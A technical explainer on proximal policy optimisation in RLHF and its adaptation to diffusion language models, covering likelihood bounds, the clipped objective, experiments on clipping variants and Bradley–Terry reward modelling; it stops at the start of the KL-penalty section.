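# Proximal policy optimisation in reinforcement learning from human feedback, and its adaptation to diffusion models

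## Two ways of generating an output, and what each says about its probability

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is an algorithm for training a model with rewards. The model produces outputs, a reward function scores them, and PPO adjusts the model's parameters to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more probable. PPO was the algorithm developers first used to fine-tune chat models on human preferences, a procedure known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, the scores come from a second network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers.

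PPO keeps each adjustment to the model small by comparing how probable an output is under the new model and under the old one. Both probabilities are easy to compute for a chat model that writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) after another. Diffusion models, the standard technique for generating images and more recently an alternative for text, work on all parts of an output at once. The probability of their finished output is usually infeasible to compute, so the first step in adapting PPO to them is to find another quantity to compute instead.

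### A language model as a policy

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule, usually partly random, for choosing an action in a given situation. A language model is a policy if we treat the prompt as the situation and the whole answer as the action. Given a prompt $c$, a model with parameters $\theta$ defines a probability $p_\theta(x \mid c)$ for every possible answer $x$, and generating text means drawing one answer from that distribution. An answer drawn during training in order to score it is called a rollout, and its score is the reward $R(c,x)$.

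The aim is to raise the average reward, $J(\theta) = \sum_x p_\theta(x \mid c)\,R(c,x)$. No computer can run through all possible answers, and the reward may come from a source without a usable derivative, such as a program that either passes its tests or fails them. The policy gradient gets around both problems. Because the gradient of $p$ equals $p$ times the gradient of $\log p$, the gradient of the sum turns back into an average over the model's own outputs:

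$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid c)}\big[\, R(c,x)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x \mid c) \,\big]$$

A few rollouts are enough to estimate that average. The method samples some answers, scores them, and raises the log-probability of each in proportion to its reward. If one answer gets a reward of 1 and another gets 0, the update raises the first and does not directly change the second. Probabilities must add up to one, so the other answers together lose what the first one gains. *Mask-Aware Policy Gradients for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) traces the method back to Williams (1992) and to Sutton and colleagues (1999).

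The formula uses the reward only as a number. It depends on the model through $\log p_\theta(x \mid c)$, so using it requires computing that quantity and its gradient. Computing PPO's clipped ratio requires the same quantity under two versions of the model.

### One token after another

An autoregressive model writes from left to right and conditions each token on everything before it. By the chain rule of probability, the log-probability of a text of $L$ tokens is then a plain sum:

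$$\log p_\theta(x) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \log p_\theta(x^\ell \mid x^{<\ell})$$

Here $x^\ell$ is the token at position $\ell$ and $x^{<\ell}$ is all the tokens before it. Each probability is also conditioned on the prompt, which the formulas omit to make them easier to read. For example, if the model gives the four tokens of "She sells old books" probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.6, each conditioned on the tokens before it, the whole answer has probability $0.5 \times 0.2 \times 0.1 \times 0.6 = 0.006$ and log-probability −5.1. This figure is exact because the model can generate the sentence in only one way.

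Scoring a sentence is also faster than writing it. The model has to run four times to write the sentence, because each run needs the token that the previous run produced. When scoring, all the tokens are already known, so a transformer (the network type behind nearly all language models) can process every position in parallel, with each position attending only to earlier ones. One forward pass, meaning one run of the network, gives all four conditional probabilities. This is useful for PPO because training scores the same rollout repeatedly as the parameters change.

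### Starting from noise

Diffusion models generate an output by reversing a process that corrupts data. For images, the corruption is usually Gaussian noise, random values from a bell curve, which a fixed procedure adds in small amounts until the noise hides the picture. *Continuous diffusion language models* (Dieleman, 2026) describes Gaussian noise as the canonical form of corruption. Developers train a network on pictures at every noise level to predict what was there before. Generation starts from pure noise, and at each step the network estimates a slightly cleaner picture. In the common random version of the procedure, the next picture is drawn from a narrow bell curve centred on that estimate. All the pixels change at every step.

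Text needs a different kind of noise, because tokens are discrete and can't be partly noised. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues, 2026) describes the widely used method, which replaces tokens with a special mask symbol. In training, a random share of the tokens in a real text is masked, anywhere from almost none to all, and the network learns to predict them from the visible tokens on either side. To generate text, the model starts with only masks and fills them in over several rounds. *LLaDA-V* (2025), which extends such a model to take images as input, gives the basic rule for each round. When the share of masks is to fall from $t$ to $s$, each masked token stays masked with probability $s/t$, and otherwise the model replaces it with its prediction. Visible tokens don't change.

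With four tokens and two rounds it might go like this:

1. The text is □ □ □ □. The network outputs a probability distribution over the vocabulary for each of the four positions. The sampler, the rule that turns predictions into the next state, picks positions one and four and draws "She" (probability 0.5) and "books" (0.4).
2. The text is She □ □ books. The network runs again, now with two words to go on, and the sampler draws "sells" (0.6) and "old" (0.25).

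Two runs of the network produced four tokens, but the sampler draws the tokens in each round independently, from separate distributions. If it had filled positions one and two in the first round, it could have drawn "She" and "sell", which are each reasonable alone but ungrammatical together. Using more rounds with fewer tokens in each reduces this risk but also reduces the speed advantage.

This kind of generation is sequential in time, although it may fill position four before position two, or both at once. People often call it "non-sequential", which is accurate only for positions. The second round could not begin until the first had finished, just as an image model cannot remove the last trace of noise before the rest. Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes diffusion as a factorisation over noise levels instead of positions. *Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion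 LLMs with Entropy-Guided Step Selection and Stepwise Advantages* (Kunde, Doudi and colleagues, 2026) goes further and treats the rounds as a finite series of decisions, each starting from the state that the last one left. That series of partly finished states is the denoising trajectory.

### Which positions, and how many at a time

The theory assumes that positions are chosen at random, but in practice this produces worse text. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), who introduced the 8-billion-parameter masked diffusion model LLaDA in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, tried an alternative. In each round, the network predicts every masked token, and the sampler keeps the predictions with the highest probability and masks the rest again. *MDPO* (2025) reports that this confidence-based rule clearly beats random choice on downstream tasks. Other samplers fill the positions where the predictions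 have the lowest entropy, meaning the probability is least spread out across tokens. According to Kuleshov and colleagues, every open-source text diffusion model now uses a heuristic of this kind.

A plain masked diffusion model generates text of a fixed length, but answers to questions vary in length. *Block Diffusion* (Arriola, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method for language models that splits the text into blocks, generates the blocks from left to right, and runs diffusion inside each one. Finished blocks serve as context for the next. The model can store its internal computations for them, as autoregressive models do, and can stop when the answer is complete. The method becomes ordinary autoregression if each block is one token, and plain diffusion if a single block covers the whole text.

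Most current systems combine these parts. Kuleshov and colleagues compare three families whose weights anyone can download:

| Model family | Starts from | Block size (tokens) | Default sampler | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | masks | 32 | highest confidence | 8 to 100 billion |
| DiffusionGemma (Google) | random tokens | 256 | entropy limit | 26 billion |
| Nemotron Diffusion (NVIDIA) | masks | 16 | highest confidence | 3 to 35 billion |

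Unlike the other models, DiffusionGemma starts with a canvas of random words from the vocabulary, and any word in the current block can still change until the block is finished. Google DeepMind reports an average of about 12 rounds per block and about 1,500 tokens per second on a single NVIDIA H100, with some loss of quality compared with Gemma 4, the autoregressive model from which it derives. Its training includes a stage of reinforcement learning. Inception's Mercury 2 is a commercial product of the same general type. None of these models has been trained at the scale of the largest autoregressive models, so it is too early to say how far the approach will go. But they are products and public releases, and their developers want to train them on rewards like any other language model.

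### The probability of the finished text

For that they need the log-probability of an answer, and here the example with the four tokens becomes awkward. The trajectory above had token probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.25, which multiply to 0.030. "She sells old books" could have come about in other ways, though. If the sampler fills exactly two positions per round, there are six ways to choose the first two, and the network makes its predictions from different visible words in each case. Continuing with invented numbers:

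| Filled first | Probability | Filled second | Probability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She, sells | 0.15 | old, books | 0.10 | 0.015 |
| She, old | 0.10 | sells, books | 0.20 | 0.020 |
| She, books | 0.20 | sells, old | 0.15 | 0.030 |
| sells, old | 0.06 | She, books | 0.40 | 0.024 |
| sells, books | 0.12 | She, old | 0.20 | 0.024 |
| old, books | 0.08 | She, sells | 0.20 | 0.016 |

If the sampler chooses the pairs at random, each row has a chance of one in six, and the probability that the model ends up with this sentence is the average of the last column, 0.0215. This is the output likelihood, the probability of a finished output summed over all the trajectories that lead to it. Turok, Schiff and colleagues (2026), in *DUEL*, write it in general form as

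$$p_\theta(x) = \sum_{\sigma} \prod_{k=1}^{K} \pi(\sigma_k \mid x^{\sigma_{<k}}) \prod_{\ell \in \sigma_k} p_\theta(x^\ell \mid x^{\sigma_{<k}})$$

where $\sigma$ is one possible order of filling, $K$ is its number of rounds, $\sigma_k$ is the set of positions filled in round $k$, and $x^{\sigma_{<k}}$ denotes the tokens already visible by then. The factor $\pi$ is the probability that the sampler picks exactly those positions. *dVLA-RL* (2026), a paper on diffusion models that control robots, splits a single round in the same way, into a choice of positions and a choice of tokens.

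Each product inside the sum is easy to compute, but there are too many of them. Four tokens can be filled in 24 orders if the sampler fills one at a time, and in 75 if it may fill any number at once. For an answer of 100 tokens the count exceeds $10^{157}$, and every order needs its own runs of the network because the visible context differs. Image models have the same problem, since the sum becomes an integral over every possible chain of intermediate pictures. This is why the literature calls the likelihood intractable. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Stable Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Language Models*, identify this intractability as the basic difference from the autoregressive case, where a single order makes the chain rule exact. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *DARE*, collected eight reinforcement learning algorithms for text diffusion models into one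 software framework, and most of them rely on some substitute for the exact log-probability.

An important exception is a sampler that always fills the positions where the network is most confident. Suppose "She" and "books" are the most likely tokens at the two most confident positions. Then the first round always fills positions one and four, so the other five rows of the table have probability zero and the likelihood of the sentence is exactly 0.030. Turok and colleagues prove this for any rule that picks positions by a fixed function of the visible tokens. To score a text, one replays the generation with the true tokens in place of sampled ones and adds up their log-probabilities.

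So "intractable" is too strong for many of the models in use, at least when they run with a plain confidence rule. However, the replay takes as many runs of the network as the original generation did, while an autoregressive model needs only one. The proof also does not cover samplers that choose positions partly at random, as the one in *dVLA-RL* does, or those that revise earlier tokens. Turok and colleagues use the method to evaluate models, which requires no gradients, but training with it would require backpropagating through every run.

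### A bound that is cheap to estimate

The usual substitute is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO, a quantity that never exceeds the log of the output likelihood. For masked diffusion it has a simple form, which goes back to work such as *Simple and Effective Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2024):

$$\mathrm{ELBO}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim \mathcal{U}[0,1]}\; \mathbb{E}_{z_t \sim q(z_t \mid x)} \left[ \frac{1}{t} \sum_{\ell\,:\, z_t^\ell = \text{mask}} \log p_\theta(x^\ell \mid z_t) \right] \;\le\; \log p_\theta(x)$$

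The symbols, from left to right:

- $x$ is the finished text under evaluation.
- $t$ is a masking rate, drawn evenly from between 0 and 1, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over such draws.
- $q(z_t \mid x)$ is the masking procedure, which hides each token of $x$ independently with probability $t$. The result is the partly masked text $z_t$.
- $p_\theta(x^\ell \mid z_t)$ is the probability that the network gives to the true token at a hidden position $\ell$ when it sees only $z_t$. The sum runs over the hidden positions.
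- $1/t$ compensates for how much is hidden. At $t = 0.5$ about half the tokens contribute to the sum, so the formula doubles it.

To compute an estimate, one draws a rate, hides tokens at that rate, runs the network once, adds up the log-probabilities it assigns to the true tokens at the hidden positions, and divides the sum by the rate. Developers initially train the model on this same objective, apart from the sign.

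The inequality comes from swapping an average and a logarithm. Turok and colleagues show that the ELBO equals the average log-probability over all random orders that generate one token at a time. The log-likelihood instead averages the probabilities first and then takes the logarithm, which by Jensen's inequality never gives a smaller value. The same inequality holds for the six orders in the two-round example, where the logarithm of the average product is −3.84 and the average of the six logarithms is −3.87. The two values would be equal only if every order gave the same product.

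A single estimate is noisy because it depends on which tokens happened to be hidden. Nie and colleagues evaluate texts with an equivalent formula that fixes the number of hidden tokens in each draw, and they find it more stable. In reinforcement learning, Liu and colleagues identify the noise as a source of unstable updates, and reducing it by averaging takes many runs per rollout.

The bound also refers to a sampler that fills positions at random, which hardly anyone uses. Turok and colleagues measured the effect on perplexity, a standard score that is lower when a model gives real text a higher probability. On the Wikitext corpus, LLaDA's 8-billion-parameter model scores 15.29 with the ELBO and 14.50 with the exact likelihood under a confidence rule (the autoregressive Llama 3 of the same size scores 7.94). Some of that improvement comes from removing the slack in the bound and some from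 choosing positions better, but the share due to each can't be determined from these two figures alone.

In block diffusion, the log-likelihood is a sum over blocks, each conditioned on the blocks before it, and the bound applies to each block's term. Arriola and colleagues show that the bound is exact for blocks of one token and loosens as blocks grow. Turok and colleagues report perplexities for block diffusion models trained on web text that are consistent with this, though the same caveat about samplers applies. The perplexity computed from the ELBO exceeds the exact perplexity by 1.00 for blocks of four tokens, 1.31 for blocks of eight and 1.51 for blocks of sixteen.

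## How the clipped objective limits each update

The policy gradient is an average over the current model's own outputs, or rollouts. After a single update, the stored rollouts come from a slightly different model, so the formula strictly requires new ones. Generating them is slow. Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, timed standard training runs for five language models and found that generating rollouts took between 37% and 67% of the total time.

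Developers therefore take several gradient steps on each batch, either by splitting it into parts and taking one step on each or by going over the same rollouts more than once. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), who introduced PPO in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, found that repeated steps on the same data with the plain policy gradient often led to destructively large changes in the policy. PPO corrects for the data having come from an earlier version of the policy, and it discourages large changes to the policy before the next batch arrives.

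### Reweighting old rollouts

The correction is importance weighting. The old policy is the copy of the model that produced the batch, and importance weighting counts each rollout according to how much more or less probable it has become since then. In place of the raw reward, PPO uses the advantage $A$, which measures how much better an output did than expected. Writing the average as a sum shows why the weighting works:

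$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{old}}}\left[\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}\,A(x)\right] = \sum_x p_{\text{old}}(x)\,\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}\,A(x) = \sum_x p_\theta(x)\,A(x)$$

The old probabilities cancel, which leaves the average advantage of outputs from the new policy. If the old policy gave an answer 10% of the time and the new one gives it 20% of the time, each copy of that answer in the old batch counts double.

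The equation is exact on average, but an estimate from a limited batch becomes less accurate as the two policies differ more. Suppose a good answer had a probability of 1 in 1,000 under the old policy and has 1 in 10 now. About nine out of ten batches of 100 rollouts from the old policy don't contain it at all, and when it does appear, it is given a weight of 100. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) show in *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* that the variance of the weighted gradient depends on the square of the ratio. The problem is worse for long answers, because the ratio for a whole answer is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If each of 1,000 tokens becomes only 1% more probable, the answer becomes about 21,000 times more probable.

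For chat models, PPO avoids this product by giving each token its own probability ratio $r_\ell$:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{old}}}\left[\sum_{\ell} r_\ell(\theta)\,A_\ell\right], \qquad r_\ell(\theta) = \frac{p_\theta(x^\ell \mid x^{<\ell})}{p_{\text{old}}(x^\ell \mid x^{<\ell})}$$

This is an approximation. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) shows that an objective of this kind has the right value and gradient at the old policy. Further away it becomes inaccurate, because it ignores how an update changes the situations the model reaches later. For text, the situation is the prompt plus the tokens written so far. In the earlier example "She sells old books", suppose an update cuts the probability of "sells" after "She" from 0.2 to 0.02. The model will then write "She sells" a tenth as often, but the ratios for "old" and "books" stay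 the same.

### The trust region that PPO replaced

The 2015 paper also derives a limit on the harm that this approximation can do:

$$J(\theta) \;\ge\; J(\theta_{\text{old}}) + L(\theta) - C \max_s D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid s)\big), \qquad C = \frac{4\,A_{\max}\,\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $s$ is a situation and $A_{\max}$ is the largest advantage in absolute value. The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less in both $J$ and $L$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}$, measures how far one distribution departs from another. For distributions $p$ and $q$, it is the sum of $p \log(p/q)$ over all possible actions and is zero only if the two are identical. An update that makes $L$ larger than the penalty therefore cannot make the policy worse.

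The penalty is far too strict to use as written. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $A_{\max} = 1$, $C$ is 39,600, so only a predicted gain of almost 40 would justify a KL divergence of 0.001. Schulman and colleagues replaced the penalty with a limit. Their algorithm, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), maximises $L$ while keeping the KL divergence, averaged over situations, below a chosen value $\delta$. The policies within this limit form the trust region.

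To enforce the condition, TRPO approximates the KL divergence by a quadratic function of the parameters, finds a direction by approximately solving a large system of linear equations, and then shortens the step until the condition holds (*Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). This takes a lot of computation for large networks. According to the 2017 paper, TRPO also doesn't work with networks that contain random noise, such as dropout, or that share parameters between the policy and the network that predicts rewards. PPO was meant to be similarly reliable using ordinary gradient steps.

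### The four cases of the clipped objective

PPO keeps the objective with one ratio per token but stops rewarding changes beyond a certain point:

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{old}}}\left[\sum_\ell \min\Big(r_\ell(\theta)\,A_\ell,\;\; \text{clip}\big(r_\ell(\theta),\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon\big)\,A_\ell\Big)\right]$$

The clip function leaves a ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$ unchanged and replaces any other ratio with the nearer end of that interval. With the common setting $\epsilon = 0.2$, the interval runs from 0.8 to 1.2.

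If a token has a probability of 0.20 under the old policy, the interval corresponds to new probabilities between 0.16 and 0.24. The table shows the objective when the new probability is outside that range, at 0.30 or 0.10.

| New probability | Ratio | Advantage | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Objective (the smaller) | Remaining gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.5 | +1 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | none |
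| 0.10 | 0.5 | +1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | raises the probability |
| 0.30 | 1.5 | −1 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 | lowers the probability |
| 0.10 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | none |

Once a good token's probability has risen by more than 20%, or a bad token's has fallen by more than 20%, a small further change leaves the objective at 1.2 or −0.8. The gradient is therefore zero, and the token contributes nothing to the next update.

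In the two middle rows, the token's probability has moved the wrong way. This can happen because all tokens share the model's parameters, so an update for one changes the probabilities of others. The objective takes the minimum so that it can correct these moves. Without the minimum, the good token at 0.10 would have a value of 0.8 and would keep that value if its probability rose to 0.11, so no gradient would bring it back. Wang, He and colleagues (2019) tried the clipped term alone in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* and found that it performed extremely badly. The minimum also ensures that the clipped objective never exceeds the unclipped one.

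Wherever a gradient remains, it has the form

$$\nabla_\theta L_\ell = A_\ell \; r_\ell(\theta)\; \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x^\ell \mid x^{<\ell})$$

which is the policy gradient for one token multiplied by the ratio.

Because the limits are relative, they affect likely and unlikely tokens differently. A token with an old probability of 0.001 reaches the upper limit at 0.0012, but one with an old probability of 0.90 can't reach it, because its new probability would have to be 1.08.

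### Why clipping doesn't set a bound

At the start of each batch the new and old policies are the same, so every ratio is exactly 1 and clipping has no effect. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) points out that the first step is therefore the same as a step on the unclipped objective. Its size depends on the learning rate, the optimiser and the steepness of the objective. *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (Hsu, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2020) notes that clipping doesn't limit the size of later steps either. It stops a token from contributing once its ratio is outside the interval, but a single large step can take the ratio far outside.

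Clipping also doesn't pull such a token's ratio back. The gradients of other tokens can push it further in the same direction, as can momentum, the part of earlier gradients that many optimisers carry over. Wang and colleagues checked a million samples from standard benchmark tasks and found the conditions for this further drift in 25% to 45% of cases, depending on the task. On almost all the tasks, some ratios exceeded 4, although the upper limit was 1.2.

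Even if every ratio stayed inside the interval, the policy could change a great deal, because the ratio covers only the token that the model sampled. If that token keeps its probability of 0.20 while an alternative falls from 0.40 to almost zero, the ratio is 1 but the KL divergence can be arbitrarily large. Wang and colleagues prove this for any policy with at least three possible actions.

In practice, the average change can still be moderate. Engstrom and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid with PPO and TRPO and measured the change at each update. The largest ratios exceeded PPO's limit under both algorithms, but the average KL divergence stayed under control with well-chosen settings. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) notes that clipping defines no formal trust region, although a separate theory, mirror learning, provides guarantees of improvement for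 the clipped objective. These guarantees don't remove the dependence on step size, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends monitoring an estimate of the KL divergence even with clipping.

Hsu and colleagues also constructed a simple task where clipping does worse than a KL penalty. Of the 100 possible actions, half give no reward, one gives an average reward of 1, and the rest give about 0.5. If a batch does not include the best action, clipping still allows the mediocre ones to become up to 20% more probable. After a few such batches the model rarely tries the best action, and in about half the runs the model never settled on it. With a learning rate a hundred times lower, clipping still failed in 15% of runs, while a version with a KL penalty succeeded in all 20 runs.

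### Evidence from simulated robots

The original case for clipping was experimental. In 2017, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues compared several ways of limiting updates on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three runs per task. They scaled the results so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result on each task scored 1.

| Limit on the update | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | −0.39 |
| Clipping, $\epsilon$ = 0.1 / 0.2 / 0.3 | 0.76 / 0.82 / 0.70 |
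| KL penalty, adjusted during training | 0.68 to 0.74 |
| KL penalty, fixed | 0.62 to 0.72 |

The KL penalties here measure distance from the old policy, which changes with every batch. RLHF also uses a KL penalty for a different purpose, and that one measures distance from the frozen starting model.

Clipping with $\epsilon = 0.2$ scored highest, but its lead over the best KL penalty was modest, and the choice of $\epsilon$ mattered about as much as the choice of method. The version without any limit scored negative because of a single task, on which the trained policy ended up much worse than a random one. The policies also had only two hidden layers of 64 units each. The comparison explains why clipping became standard, but it can't show that clipping is the best choice for a language model.

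Engstrom and colleagues questioned whether clipping explained PPO's success even on simulated robots. They found nine additions in OpenAI's standard implementation of PPO that the 2017 paper barely mentioned or left out, such as rescaling rewards, lowering the learning rate over time and capping the overall size of the gradient. They tested every combination of four of these on two walking tasks, tuning the learning rate for each. Reward scaling, the learning-rate schedule and network initialisation all had a large effect. The additions affected the final reward more than the choice between PPO and TRPO did.

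According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Engstrom and colleagues also found that PPO with clipping disabled performed indistinguishably from the full algorithm. This seems to contradict the score of −0.39, but the 2017 comparison kept most other settings fixed, whereas Engstrom and colleagues searched for the best set of additions for the version without clipping. It is plausible that updates need some limit, and that a suitable learning rate and scaling can provide it as well as clipping can.

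### Removing the clip or the ratio in language models

In the gradient formula above, the ratio weights each token's contribution and determines whether clipping removes that contribution. Zhang and colleagues tested these two functions separately. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on Countdown, a task in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a PPO variant that keeps the clipped objective but judges each answer against the average reward of several answers to the same prompt.

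With two updates per batch, setting the weight to 1 hardly affected stability and only slightly slowed improvement. Removing clipping while keeping the weight made training unstable. This makes sense because the weight matters little as long as ratios stay close to 1. Setting the weight to 1 biases the gradient, but clipping already introduces bias.

Clipping made little difference when the researchers repeated the test with Dr. GRPO, a variant that typically makes smaller updates because it doesn't divide advantages by the spread of rewards in the group. After 300 steps, the final reward was 0.74 with clipping and 0.73 without. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the smaller updates, an explanation that fits the earlier results on simulated robots.

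Clipping has no effect when there is only one update per batch, because every ratio is then 1. When Zhang and colleagues trained GRPO this way, it improved at first and then collapsed within 800 steps. A weak penalty on KL divergence from the starting model didn't prevent this, and the reward fell to zero at around step 900. The rollouts were fresh at every step, so old data can't explain the collapse. They tried only one penalty strength in this setting, and a stronger one might have worked.

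Their own method, likelihood-gated policy optimisation (LGPO), does not use the ratio. It is based on the fact that when one probability $p$ in a distribution moves by a small amount $\delta$, the KL divergence between the old and new distributions is at least about $\delta^2 / (2p(1-p))$. For a change of 0.01, this bound is 0.0002 at $p = 0.5$ but 0.0026 at $p = 0.98$. LGPO therefore discards answers the model is already very confident about, which it defines as those with a geometric mean token probability above 0.86.

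LGPO remained stable with one update per batch. With four, it averaged 26.0% on four mathematics benchmarks for the 3-billion-parameter model, compared with 25.5% for GRPO. Discarding the same share of answers at random led to collapse within 100 steps, so it matters which answers are discarded. One pass through the training data took 2.85 hours with LGPO and 3.37 with GRPO, because LGPO doesn't compute probabilities under the old policy. The saving would be smaller if GRPO reused the probabilities recorded during generation. The experiments cover only models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on tasks with automatic checks, but the result is relevant to diffusion models, for which the ratio is much harder to compute.

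Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026), in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, keep the ratio and replace clipping with a penalty that grows with distance:

$$L^{\text{CFPO}}_\ell = r_\ell A_\ell - \frac{|A_\ell|}{2\epsilon}\,(r_\ell - 1)^2$$

For an advantage of +1 and $\epsilon = 0.2$, this objective is highest at a ratio of 1.2, where clipping would begin. At a ratio of 1.5, its slope with respect to the ratio is −1.5, so the next update tends to bring the token's ratio back towards 1.2. The clipped objective has zero slope at a ratio of 1.5.

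The researchers compared clipping-free policy optimisation (CFPO) with GRPO on Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, varying the number of training passes over the same rollouts. Starting from the base models, GRPO collapsed at 8 passes for the two smaller sizes and at 16 for the largest. CFPO lasted longer but also broke down at 16 passes for the 1.5-billion and 7-billion models. It learned more slowly at first but reached similar scores on competition mathematics. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, it scored lower than GRPO for the 1.5-billion and 7-billion models.

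Reusing the same answers appears to be more dangerous than a moderate delay between generating and using them. Zhang and colleagues' GRPO runs stayed stable with 16 updates per batch, but each update used a different part of the batch, so training used every answer only once. Çağatan and colleagues also found that splitting a batch into eight parts did not by itself cause collapse.

Çağatan and colleagues also ran an RLHF experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and a learned reward. With clipping, answers grew longer as the reward rose. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which another model judges the answers, the win rate was 18.2% with clipping and 17.1% with CFPO. After correction for length, it was 7.3% with clipping and 11.3% with CFPO. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, the score fell from 59.6 before training to 47.0 with clipping and 55.6 with CFPO.

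These differences may come from how strongly CFPO restrains the model rather than from the shape of its penalty. CFPO also discourages changes inside the clipping interval, so it restrains the model more than clipping does for the same $\epsilon$. The experiments used default settings throughout, and a narrower interval or a lower learning rate might have given clipping some of the same benefits.

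### Training on very old rollouts

Tian and colleagues made 1,024 updates between rounds of generation, whereas standard training makes about four. With the usual clipping interval of 0.8 to 1.2, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model soon stopped improving because clipping removed the contribution of more and more tokens. With an interval of 0 to 5, the model learned quickly and then collapsed. The probability ratio cannot fall below 0, so this interval never clips a token with a negative advantage, and training can keep lowering that token's probability indefinitely.

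The researchers traced the collapse to answers with negative advantages. They looked for tokens whose probability had dropped below one ten-thousandth of its old value. Excluding only those tokens from the updates didn't help, because the gradient is multiplied by the ratio, so their contribution was already tiny. Excluding the tokens that came after them in the same answer prevented the collapse.

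The approximation described earlier with "She sells" explains this. Once the model has almost stopped writing a certain opening, it rarely reaches the words that follow. The ratios of those later words do not reflect this, so the words continue to produce large updates even when each token is clipped according to its own ratio.

μ-GRPO keeps the wide interval but drops any answer that has a negative advantage and contains even one of these very improbable tokens. With this method, the Qwen2.5 model averaged 48.0% on five mathematics benchmarks in 18.1 hours, compared with 47.3% in 23.7 hours for standard GRPO and 41.8% for GRPO with the usual interval and 1,024 updates per batch. On an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, μ-GRPO was less accurate than standard GRPO (48.2% compared with 50.3%) but took less than half the time. Each score comes from the run's best checkpoint, chosen on the same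 benchmarks, so all the scores are somewhat optimistic and would not show a decline late in training.

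## The reward: learned human preferences and the penalty for drifting away

The reward determines the direction in which PPO changes a model, while clipping limits how fast it changes. For some tasks, an automatic check can supply the reward, such as running a program's tests. No such check exists for a helpful answer or a good summary, so RLHF uses the predictions of a reward model, a network trained on people's choices between outputs. These predictions are reliable only for outputs similar to the ones people judged, which is the main reason RLHF also penalises the policy for drifting from its starting point.

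### From choices to scores

People are better at choosing between answers than at grading them. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at first asked labellers to rate answers from 1 to 10. Good labellers used the scale differently from one another, and their ratings drifted as the model's outputs changed during training, so the researchers switched to asking which of several answers was best.

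Developers usually turn such choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each answer $x$ to a prompt $c$ a score $R(c,x)$ and assumes that people prefer answer $x_1$ to answer $x_2$ with probability

$$P(x_1 \succ x_2 \mid c) = \frac{e^{R(c,x_1)}}{e^{R(c,x_1)} + e^{R(c,x_2)}} = \sigma\big(R(c,x_1) - R(c,x_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

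If the scores are 2.0 and 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and the first answer wins 82% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, gives the formula for the version that Christiano and colleagues introduced in 2017 for agents in simulated environments. In that work, people compared short segments of behaviour, and a segment's score was the sum of the predicted rewards at each step. For language models, one score covers the whole answer.

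The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Its parameters $\phi$ are fitted by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(R_\phi(c,x_w) - R_\phi(c,x_l)\big)\big]$$

where $x_w$ is the answer that the person chose and $x_l$ is the one they rejected. For the pair with scores 2.0 and 0.5, the loss is 0.20 if the person chose the first answer and 1.70 if they chose the second. The second case also produces a gradient about four and a half times as large, so surprising choices change the scores most.

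The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding a constant to every answer's score does not change its result. Developers therefore fix the zero point by convention. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) shifted the scores so that human-written summaries averaged 0.

The formula also treats disagreement between people as noise around one shared scale. If 60% of labellers prefer short answers and 40% prefer long ones, the reward model scores short answers 0.4 points higher, and a policy trained on it may give everyone short answers. Disagreement is common. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

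### The penalty, token by token

The objective in RLHF is the average score minus a KL penalty:

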